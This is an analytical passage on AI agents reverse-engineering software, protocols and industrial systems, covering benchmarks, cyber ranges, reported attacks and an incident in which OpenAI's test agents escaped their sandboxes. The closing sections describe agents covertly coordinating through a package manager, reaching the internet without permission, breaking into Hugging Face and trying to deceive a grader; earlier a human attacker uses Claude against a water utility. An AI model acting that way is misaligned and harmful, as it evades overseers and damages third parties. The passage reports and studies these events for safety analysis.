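Every model solved every binary in the protocol task, including the protected ones, at least once in four attempts, so this task no longer distinguishes the leading models. The game task still does. One likely reason is that a client uses most of its protocol code whenever it connects, while the game task requires finding hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play.

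GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 66% of the protocol binaries in the public test, so it did much better in the internal runs. Since it had already solved nearly all the unprotected binaries, most of the gain must have come from protected ones. But the internal runs had no budget cap or safeguards, and they used the companies' own agent software instead of the public test's basic software. The results don't show which of these differences mattered most.

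The amount of reasoning also affected the results. Across all areas, GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@1 was 5.8% at medium effort and 55.8% at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra reached 72.2% at medium effort while producing about a seventh as much text as GPT-5.6 Sol did at the maximum. The internal evaluation's 16,768 attempts would have cost about $566,000 in total at the companies' prices.

### When recognition replaces analysis

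Contamination is a particular problem in tests of reverse engineering because even vague recognition helps. An agent that recognises a well-known compression program knows what the program is for and roughly how its parts fit together before analysing anything. The score then measures memory rather than capability, as DAPLab, a Columbia University project page about SRE-Bench, explains.

Spence and colleagues tested this with three compression programs: a new one of about 1,100 lines, an established public one in which they had changed about 200 lines, and the full-sized private compressor from SRE-Bench. Each was compiled in the same eight ways, without protection.

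| Program | Model | Binaries fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 min |
| Small, private | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 min |
| Public, slightly changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 of 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 min |
| Public, slightly changed | GPT-5.5 | 8 of 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 min |
| Full-sized, private | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 8 | $31.45 | 94.6 min |
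| Full-sized, private | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 8 | $24.37 | 97.4 min |

The changed public program was almost as easy as the small private one, and the full-sized private program took roughly ten times as long. Spence and colleagues conclude that a test needs both secrecy and realistic size. The results support this, but they don't isolate the effect of memorization. The private compressor combines six modified algorithms with its own error correction, so it may just be more complicated than the public one. A cleaner experiment would give the same large program to two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on the program's source code.

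Memory affects some public tests much more than others. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied agents on 88 tasks from capture-the-flag contests, in which participants analyse a program to find a secret piece of text called a flag. When given only the written description of each task, without the program, the models still produced correct flags for tasks from picoCTF, a contest for students. They could only have remembered these flags. Tasks from NYU-CTF, another collection, showed very little sign of this. The agents also still solved most of the tasks they had solved before when the researchers renamed or reworded them, so they were doing real analysis as well.

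### What protection costs the analyst

Software makers have long tried to make their programs hard to analyse. SRE-Bench includes 44 protection techniques of its own, such as keeping code encrypted until it runs, detecting analysis tools or adding misleading clues. Spence and colleagues compared protected and unprotected versions of programs, otherwise compiled the same way.

The protection software cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average score from 4.69 to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points. Its cost per point rose by about half, from $2.15 to $3.18, while GPT-5.6 Sol's more than tripled, from $6.52 to $22.39. For weaker models that scored at all, the cost per point rose 9- to 35-fold. These figures exclude firmware, one of the five areas, because the protection software doesn't work on it.

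For protocols, the effect on GPT-5.6 Sol seems to depend heavily on the programming language. In Vals AI's list of runs, the model completed 7 of the 8 protected Go binaries but 4 of the 18 gradable ones in other languages. The benchmark's developers don't explain this pattern, and it may not hold for other programs.

Compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to run faster and makes it harder for human analysts to follow, had almost no effect on the four strongest models. Removing the names of functions and variables lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's. Weaker models seem to rely on names.

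The developers also put notices in the programs asking AI agents not to analyse them. Capable agents dismissed the notices in one reasoning step. In one case, a notice helped an agent find the protected code, so the developers switched the feature off.

The results give software makers little reason to expect protection to keep a protocol secret from the strongest models. In the internal tests, GPT-6 Astra solved at least 93.8% of the binaries within four attempts under each of the eight combinations of protection. Protection still has some value if it makes analysis expensive enough to deter people with small budgets.

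### Refusals and wrong answers

Only 181 of GPT-6 Astra's 262 runs were gradable, which leaves a large gap in its public score. The missing runs include all those on games and firmware binaries. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* attributes the gap to frequent refusals on cyber safety grounds, although the benchmark deliberately leaves out exploit development. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that the model's cyber capability meets the threshold OpenAI calls Critical, which may explain the refusals.

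The refusals also inflate the average of 5.55, because games were among the model's weaker areas in the internal tests. The refusals had much less effect on what the model could do without safeguards. A refusal is as unhelpful as a wrong answer to someone analysing old equipment or malware with the public version, though it is easier to recognise.

A wrong answer can be much harder to spot. In the internal test, GPT-6 Astra fell short of full marks in 126 of its 1,048 attempts. It solved 191 of the 262 binaries in all four attempts, never solved 2, and had both right and wrong attempts on the other 69. The private grader separated the right attempts from the wrong ones, but a user without it would have to choose. Picking one of the four attempts at random would succeed 88.0% of the time, the same as pass@1. Only a user who can reliably recognise a correct solution could reach 99.2%, the share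 of binaries solved at least once. Spence and colleagues didn't test whether the model could recognise correct solutions itself.

This problem may be less serious for a real protocol than for the benchmark as a whole. If a server returns the requested file, the user knows the client works for that request. But an incomplete client could still fail later on a message nobody has tried, as some of the reconstructed circuits did in the black-box tests.

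### How agents go wrong

In *Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (2026), Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro 24 reverse-engineering tasks from 2025 contests, with up to three attempts per task. With a decompiler available, Claude Code solved 15 and Codex 14. ChatGPT solved 19 in its own environment. The researchers also examined the logs of failed attempts.

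They identified four recurring weaknesses:

- Agents assumed that unfamiliar code followed patterns common in their training data.
- They treated the output of their tools, or their own guesses, as established fact.
- They lost track of earlier evidence during long runs.
- They kept to a failing plan when they should have tried something else.

In one task, the program used the XTEA cipher but included constants that resembled those of two other ciphers. In several runs, the agent settled on the wrong cipher and tried to prove that choice correct. In another task, the decompiler's output made a decoy function appear to check the user's input. The program never ran this function, but several agents worked out an input that would have satisfied it. An agent that made the same kind of mistake with a protocol might reconstruct a convincing set of messages that no real client sends.

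Removing the decompiler made little difference, even though human analysts routinely start with one. The outcome was the same on 20 of the 24 tasks. Of the other four, agents solved three only without the decompiler and one only with it. With so few tasks and attempts, those four differences could easily be due to chance.

To find where runs stalled, Benkraouda and colleagues divided reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to producing the flag, and scored nine models on each. On hard tasks, agents usually mapped the program's structure but didn't work out what its central code did or what conditions a correct input had to meet. In successful runs, agents moved on from analysis to building a solution, while in failed runs they tended to analyse the same program again.

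Larger budgets and more reasoning turned few of these failures into successes, which Benkraouda and colleagues take as a sign that the models lacked the necessary competence. In SRE-Bench, however, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate almost tenfold. The two studies used different tasks and agent software, so it is unclear which result applies more widely. Either way, spending alone is a poor guide to success, since Vals AI points out that the most expensive runs were mostly on protected programs that the agent never solved.

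### Protocols in Android apps

A 2026 Princeton undergraduate thesis, *LLM-Driven Automation of Reverse Engineering for Proprietary Network Protocols*, applied agents to real phone apps. Anyone can download an app and inspect its code, so outsiders commonly have the client but not the documentation. The agent could read an app's code and observe the app running.

The agent was first tested on six families of protocols that human experts had already analysed, and it fully reproduced the results for five. The model may have been trained on text about some of that earlier work. The thesis then applied the agent to 108 apps. Of 63 distinct proprietary protocol implementations analysed in depth, 39 counted as successes. The agent decrypted the traffic of 21 of these. It fully reconstructed the other 18 but could not recover the content of recorded messages.

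Sound encryption should produce that last group, since having the client doesn't reveal other users' keys. In 30 of its 119 analyses, however, the agent judged that an eavesdropper could decrypt the traffic, and the thesis confirmed this for 28 of them. Developers often get such protocols from shared software kits, so one weak design can expose the users of many apps.

The agent struggled with heavily obfuscated machine code, behaviour that appears only while an app is running, and apps that resist observation. Princeton has embargoed the full text of the thesis until July 2027, so its definition of a successful analysis is not yet public. This makes the overall success rate of 62% harder to interpret. It matters less for the 28 confirmed weaknesses, because being able to decrypt the traffic is a fairly clear test.

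### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares an agent with and without the program while keeping everything else equal. SEMPRE comes closest. With background knowledge forbidden, o3 scored 0.44 for fields from the messages alone, and the full system scored 0.72. But SEMPRE also makes the model search through many layouts and revise its answers. Some of the improvement may come from that procedure, and measuring how much would require testing SEMPRE without the program.

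The SRE-Bench task would be completely different without the client. The protocol uses its own version of encryption, so the traces alone would reveal little. The agent couldn't negotiate new keys with the server either, because the method is part of what it has to discover. A model that solves the task every time with the client might make no progress without it. GPT-6 Astra's mixed results on circuits that it could only probe are a better guide to that situation, though a circuit is a very different target.

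Other work on agents that analyse binaries often leaves out networking. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (2026) excludes tasks that require it, and Nishizaka and colleagues chose only tasks that an agent could solve without contacting a server.

How much this gap matters depends on whether the agent can get a client program for the service. A phone app is easy to download, but a company's internal service may have no client that an outsider can obtain. An agent in a sandbox could be in either position, depending on whether the sandbox contains a program that already communicates with the service.

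## Evidence on offensive use: competitions, test ranges and reported attacks

An agent that can recover a protocol helps an attacker only if the attacker was held back by not knowing it. Attacks on industrial plants are a good place to check whether attackers are held back in this way, because plants use many proprietary protocols and investigators have been studying such attacks since the 2010 discovery of Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility.

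### What an industrial attacker has to know

The best historical example of attackers being hindered by the need to learn a protocol is TRITON, malware used in 2017 against an oil and gas plant in Saudi Arabia. It targeted the plant's safety controllers, which shut equipment down when conditions become dangerous. These controllers used a proprietary protocol with no public specification, so the malware's developers had to learn it before they could write software for it. They may well have had some of the manufacturer's software to study, which would have been much richer evidence than traffic alone.

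The attackers learned the protocol, but their attack failed. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) recounts that an error in the malware put the safety system into a fail-safe state and shut the plant down without lasting damage. Without that error, the attackers would have had access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical harm. The same safety device was in use at 18,000 other sites, but the malware would have needed changes to work at any of them.

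Cary and Cebul count obscure and proprietary protocols among an attacker's difficulties, but understanding them is only one part of what the industry calls process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of the plant. To burst a pipeline, an attacker would need to know how its pumps communicate, which pumps serve the targeted stretch, how much pressure the pipe can take and which safety devices would activate. Little of this knowledge carries over from one site to the next, since two factories that make the same product may have very different control systems. Attackers have spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting.

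Attackers who study an industrial plant from inside its network risk being discovered. In 2014 a copy of Havex, malware that gathers information about industrial networks, reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown by accident, which led the plant's staff to find it. Other attackers have caused disruption without complete knowledge of their target. Russian military intelligence blacked out part of Kyiv in 2016 with malware called CRASHOVERRIDE, which identified some of its targets automatically. But power returned within hours, and an attempt to disable the grid's protective equipment failed.

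### Controllers that accept commands from anyone

Many plants use traditional Modbus, which is public and does not check who is sending, so an attacker has no protocol to work out. A proprietary protocol may be no obstacle either if the attacker can get the manufacturer's configuration software, which already uses it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* reports that US agencies have been tracking a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has used such software since at least March 2026 to reach controllers in government buildings, water systems and the energy sector. The controllers were exposed and accepted the connection, so the group did not need a software flaw. It copied project files and altered the data on operators' screens.

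Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team of the Russian company Kaspersky, surveyed about forty incidents from the second quarter of 2026. Its researchers describe many modern attempts on industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". Help Net Security, drawing on the survey, argues that the attempts are clumsy because few attackers have the necessary engineering knowledge. That explanation is mostly Help Net Security's own.

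Its main example is an attack on an Israeli food producer, in which an intruder destroyed the refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Profero, the firm that handled the response, attributes the attack to an Iranian state-directed group. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder had to understand refrigeration to know which ones would wreck the compressors. Fast16, sabotage software from 2005 that SentinelLabs recently uncovered, is an even clearer example of an attack that depended on subject knowledge. It falsified the results of engineering simulations, including some relevant to nuclear weapons, and never communicated with machinery, so its developers needed to know a good deal of physics but no industrial protocols.

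ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, fits the argument less well. The security company Darktrace found that it deletes itself because of a mistake in the code that checks whether it has reached its target. It only partly supports Modbus, its support for DNP3 and S7comm is incomplete, and its sabotage function does nothing to the water. The faulty check and half-written protocol support look more like unfinished programming than a lack of domain knowledge, which is Help Net Security's explanation, since Modbus is fully documented.

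A list of known attacks can't settle the question, because it probably leaves out anyone who reached a controller, couldn't understand its protocol and gave up. Surveys are therefore likely to understate how often protocols stop attackers. Network scans provide some evidence. Between September and November 2025, Cato Networks counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read Modbus registers, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries. All the attempts to write came from one machine. This is consistent with reaching a controller being easy and knowing what to change being hard, although researchers and cautious criminals would also read without writing.

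The need to know the protocol therefore seems to be a barrier to attacking specialised equipment such as safety controllers, at least for attackers who can't get the maker's software. It hardly matters for the many exposed controllers that use public protocols, where an agent would help an attacker more by explaining how the plant works than by decoding its messages.

### The 2025 Dragos competition

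A 48-hour capture-the-flag contest held in October 2025 by Dragos, an industrial security company, provides some evidence on whether agents have industrial skills. More than 1,000 teams competed on 34 challenges, which covered recorded industrial traffic, malware, system logs and hardware. In *Cybersecurity AI in OT*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and five colleagues (2025) describe how their AI system, CAI, performed. All seven work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and alias1, the language model it used, so they had a commercial interest in a good result.

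The table compares CAI with the human team that eventually won. Scores leave out the points that teams lost by taking hints.

| Time since start | CAI | Eventual winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| 2 hours | 2,900 | 7,300 |
| 7 hours | 11,700 | 8,700 |
| 10 hours | 15,100 | 15,900 |
| 24 hours | 18,900 | 18,900 |
| 48 hours | 18,900 | 19,900 |

CAI held first place between the seventh and eighth hours, solved 32 challenges and finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues stress that it reached 10,000 points 37% faster than the average of the top five human teams. However, one of those five started slowly and took more than 20 hours, which makes the average much slower. The fastest human team reached 10,000 points only ten minutes after CAI.

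The paper also presents the sixth place as the result of a handicap, because CAI was stopped after 24 hours as part of the experiment. Elsewhere it gives another reason for stopping: the remaining challenges seemed to need specialist knowledge or creative insight that the system lacked. Only two challenges were left, one of which no team solved. Only the top three teams solved the other, a 1,000-point hardware challenge that CAI had failed even with human help. At best, a second day could have brought CAI level with the winners.

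People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers, gave some guidance and occasionally brought in other companies' models. CAI also took every available hint. In one 400-point reverse-engineering challenge, the answer was stored as readable text inside the program, and the hint more or less revealed this. CAI's solution was recorded within seven minutes, but this is little evidence of how it would handle a program that hides anything.

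About a third of CAI's points came from the two categories that involved recorded traffic. The protocols named for these challenges are Modbus and DNP3, which are decades old and have public specifications. A good score there shows that an agent can quickly apply what it knows about industrial protocols, but not that it could infer one it had never seen. Contest organisers also guarantee that every puzzle has an answer, and a wrong guess does no damage.

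The same pattern still held the following summer, at least in general security contests. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams using AI worked faster on benchmarks run by the training company Hack The Box, but the best human team solved more challenges.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network on which people or agents can practise attacks. Unlike a contest puzzle, it requires a long series of actions, each depending on the ones before. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built several. The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Zero Energy, the newest and hardest, simulates a well-defended company network.

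| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
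| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower is the most relevant test range for industrial interfaces. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed it at first, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* cautions that this doesn't show the model is bad at industrial attacks, because it got stuck in the office part of the network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stalled there too, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Neither agent got far enough to attack the industrial equipment properly, so that equipment wasn't what stopped them.

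A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Each success shows that the model could handle the industrial part once it reached it. A range score doesn't measure how much of that came from already knowing the equipment's protocol and how much the agent had to work out during the attempt.

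AISI's results for Zero Energy, published on 1 December 2026, are much more decisive. Unlike The Last Ones, this range has no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and lasted 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

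AISI also saw the models, for the first time in its ranges, form hypotheses about the network, test them, and build or repair tools when the existing ones didn't work. GPT-6 Astra did the same kind of work on circuits it could only probe, and an agent would have to do it with an unfamiliar interface on a real network.

The result does not show how often the models would succeed against real companies, for several reasons. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important of these for agents that learn by probing, because experiments on an unfamiliar system tend to produce errors and odd messages that a defender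 could notice. AISI's earlier ranges also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

A Booz Allen test on physical equipment is more relevant to unfamiliar interfaces. The consultancy gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory with systems they did not know. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective, changed their approach when blocked, and moved machinery. In one case, they got from a compromised device at the network's edge to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

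If Booz Allen's scenarios resemble real plants, attackers could need far less time to study a target than the months they once spent. But an unfamiliar system can still use familiar protocols, so the result doesn't prove that the models inferred an undocumented one. The history of industrial attacks also shows that moving a piece of equipment is much easier than causing a particular kind of damage. Booz Allen also sells security services to the organisations that such a result would alarm.

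### What AI contributed in reported cases

The clearest public case of an attacker using AI against an industrial target comes from Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into nine government bodies and stole large amounts of data, relying on Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for much of the technical work. Help Net Security summarises the security firm Gambit's investigation of the whole campaign and Dragos's investigation of the intrusion at Monterrey's municipal water utility.

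Claude wrote all 17,000 lines of the program that the intruder used inside the utility's network, and revised it during the attack. The intruder had been looking for data to steal, but Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial systems as a valuable and critical target, and the intruder told it to attack the gateway. The login attempts failed because the utility had reasonably good passwords. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder saw anything behind the gateway.

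A person chose the victim, gave the orders and supplied feedback, unlike in incidents where agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. Claude helped with programming and explained what the gateway was for. It did not work out an undocumented protocol, and never reached a stage where it needed to.

Help Net Security argues that industrial attacks have been rare because attackers lacked this kind of explanation. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from Monterrey alone. An intruder who recognises that a gateway leads to a water plant is still far from knowing how to damage the plant, and many capable intruders would have recognised it without help. But this intruder apparently had not, which bears on a prediction Cary and Cebul made in 2020. They expected machine learning to help skilled industrial attackers fail less often but not to help unskilled ones. They were thinking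 of models trained on data from a particular plant. A general assistant that can explain an industrial network to a newcomer may instead help the least skilled most.

In research by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, CAI examined one manufacturer's consumer heat pumps and showed that an outsider could change their heating settings remotely. The paper describes the work as free of human intervention in one place and semi-autonomous in another, so it is unclear how much people contributed. The weaknesses were mostly poor passwords and services left open to the internet. As at Monterrey, access mattered more than undocumented details of how the device communicates.

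Kaspersky's survey includes other groups that appear to have used AI to write malware, among them one that targets Russian defence companies. These cases are evidence that AI helps attackers with programming, but none involves a particular industrial interface. Kaspersky's researchers also think attackers will eventually benefit from the engineering knowledge that builds up in public AI models as industrial companies put their technical problems to them. No attack so far supports this forecast.

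### How quickly the tools are spreading

AI reverse engineering has spread beyond specialists. InfoQ's *Reverse Engineer Anything Project Brings AI Agents to Binary Analysis* (2026) describes a free, open-source project that connects general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex to the programs professional analysts use to examine binaries. The project has more than 200,000 stars on GitHub, a very large number for such a specialised activity. A star is only a bookmark, so the number measures interest, and most of the people who starred the project have probably never taken a program apart.

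The time needed has also fallen sharply. In one of AISI's reverse-engineering tasks, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to do what could take a human expert about 12 hours, according to Digital Today. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in expert working time, had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's set, which take experts about 12 hours, so the tests can no longer measure the models' limit.

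Companies can monitor and restrict how people use models that run on their own servers, but they lose that control over open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run in private. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on its cyber tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Safeguards hardly hindered the testing. An attempt at a test range that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models.

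OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. The seven-month figure, from the ranges, is also based on fewer tests than the four-month one. For protocols, SRE-Bench results are mixed, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 but only about a third as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

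### What defenders gain

Malware analysts stand to gain a lot from AI agents, because they spend much of their time reconstructing programs without the source code. The security company Intezer had agents rebuild the source code of a backdoor from a family that Cisco's researchers attribute to Turla, a hacking group. Zorz (2026), in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack*, reports that the agents produced about 3,100 lines of code. When Intezer compiled the code, a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. That score measures only structural similarity, so Intezer compared the behaviour of each function separately.

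Intezer also rebuilt the desktop program of Slack, the workplace messaging service, well enough to add a feature of its own. Slack's server isn't available to download, so the agents wrote a compatible one using the client program's network traffic and Slack's documentation. They had far more information than someone facing an undocumented protocol would, and a server that works with one client may lack many of the real server's functions. Malware analysts also often have to imitate a server that is no longer online, but they have no documentation.

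Zorz passes on Intezer's advice that software makers should scramble their code to slow agents down. Scrambling hinders the makers' competitors, criminals and security researchers alike, because they all use the same agents. The delay would probably be short, since such protection did little to hinder GPT-6 Astra in SRE-Bench.

Owners of old equipment could also benefit, by reconstructing documentation they have lost or never had. The best evidence for this comes from PVParser, which relied on historian records to find water plants' measurements in their network traffic. Defenders keep this advantage only while those records stay private. Cary and Cebul had already urged plants in 2020 to protect their historians, because an attacker could use the same records to model the process.

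Audits are getting cheaper as well. In one experiment, AISI had several models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system. One model found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other people's data, for less than £150 in model usage. AISI's engineers could follow the reasoning but thought a routine review would probably have missed the attack. The whole project cost less than £1,000, which is affordable for organisations that could never pay for a team of specialists.

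Finding a weakness sooner protects people only if someone fixes it. Alias Robotics reported the faults in the heat pumps to the manufacturer and to Spain's national cybersecurity institute in June 2025. More than 120 days later the devices were still vulnerable, although changing their settings would have fixed them. AISI has two estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the shorter is about as long as this delay.

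## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and what it shows about sandboxes

An agent on a test range is supposed to attack only the simulated network. In July 2026, agents whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through an internal service that the sandboxes relied on, so the incident is some evidence of how well agents can discover what a service will do. They also misjudged the test's grader, which led to much of the attack.

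### What a sandbox connects to

Most tests require a sandbox with some outside connections. The agent has to send commands and receive their output, and a grader has to collect the answer. The test may also include a target program on another machine, and many tasks require software packages, which are ready-made components that programmers download and build on. Each connection is an interface, and the service behind it may accept requests that its operators never considered.

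OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its sandboxes got packages from Artifactory, a commercial package manager that the company hosted itself, so they didn't have to contact public package sites directly. But the package manager needed internet access to fetch the packages, and many sandboxes shared it. Blocking a sandbox's internet connection therefore didn't by itself prevent an agent from using the package manager to reach the internet or to learn about other agents.

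OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the incident, but such tests cover only the requests testers think to try. Ordinary package installation reveals little about how a service handles unusual requests, just as ordinary logins did not reveal the faults that Bäumer and colleagues found in SSH servers. OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, some running for several days. Together they probably probed the service far more than any tester had.

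### From the package manager to Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. The table, based mostly on OpenAI's technical report, lists the main events of 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note in the package manager asking other agents for a missing file |
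| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team notices both this and the messages |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders find that agents in an ExploitGym run are using the package manager as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Heavy use by agents makes the package manager fail; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes cyber evaluations |
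| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems until the company locks them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| 19–20 July | An alert about activity in OpenAI's own systems leads the company to evidence that its agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

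Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, visited OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of these attackers ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

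The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. In its forensic analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reports.

Hugging Face detected the attack well before OpenAI did. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Hugging Face said it had informed law enforcement but didn't know which model the attacker was using. Guardrails on the commercial models it first tried blocked its forensic work, while the attacking agents ran with reduced safeguards.

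OpenAI's alert on 19 July came from a separate attack, in which agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company linked the two attacks when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials.

Axios reports in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. The 27 June alert is the hardest to excuse, because responders had already identified the message board by then. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls it "utterly insane" that OpenAI let the models continue after the outage. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

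### What the agents worked out about the service

The agents' first message board used a shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages. They discovered by trying things that the login also let them leave notes for one another. This did not depend on a software flaw. Wijk and colleagues understand that the package manager was not explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating, so it may have been working as its makers intended.

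Agents later found previously unknown flaws in the package manager and in Hugging Face's software. That took considerable skill, but both were established systems of a familiar kind. Artifactory is a commercial product, and the models had very probably learned about it or similar products in training. Once they had internet access, they could also look things up. The agents mainly had to find out how a known kind of service would respond to unusual requests, which is a different problem from decoding messages in an unknown format. Their task resembled the work on ChiProgramBench circuits that agents recognised and then investigated, except that here they also looked for flaws.

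Using the message board involved something closer to protocol inference. Its messages were dense strings of abbreviations, with no manual, and agents kept inventing new conventions for addressing one another, splitting files into pieces and proving who had written a message. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Newcomers picked up the conventions quickly. One agent set up a personal inbox after seeing another inbox that was only about seven minutes old. Wijk and colleagues suggest this was easy because the agents were copies of the same or similar models, working on similar tasks. A protocol designed by strangers would probably be much harder to infer.

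Working as a group also let the agents run risky experiments. L* requires the learner to be able to start afresh. An agent that crashes its own container may not be able to, but this group had hundreds of containers. Agents that were running out of budget sometimes volunteered for tests that could end their runs, so that the others could learn from the results.

The agents' conclusions were not always sound. When containers occasionally reset themselves, the agents first blamed a shortage of memory, then sensibly dropped the idea when others reported resets without one. But one agent inferred a regular schedule from very few cases and told others to prepare for the next reset, which did not come when predicted. GPT-4o made the same kind of mistake in Geng and colleagues' tests.

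### A wrong model of the grader

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without solving it. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks, but most of the agents spent the following days trying to use deception to pass a check that did not exist.

The published ExploitGym paper and code count a run as successful only if the agent finds the right flag through the intended weakness. The agents concluded that a second model would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. But OpenAI's own version of the grader checked only the flag. OpenAI says the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score."

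Their belief was wrong but reasonable. The paper supported it, and the task instructions told them to use only the intended weakness and warned that they would fail otherwise. They made the mistake of treating a description of the system as proof of how this particular copy worked.

The agents also had no easy way to find out whether the second check existed. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, and the others never saw its score. At least one agent seems to have decided to rely on the flag it had worked out. If it did, it should have passed, but the group would not have known. Some volunteers tried to pass on information about the grader after submitting. One revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader, but that was too little to settle the question. More than a thousand agents could therefore share a false belief for days, even though a single visible score would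 have refuted it.

The two published accounts differ on why this led to Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat by looking up solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that most wanted to learn how the grader worked. They had AI agents label the motives of 100 attackers who joined during the busiest hour, and the labels included an interest in the grader for 97 and in solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89. When the labelling agents had to choose one main motive, they chose the grader for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers had no time to check the labels carefully, and the motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might also show how the grader had treated it.

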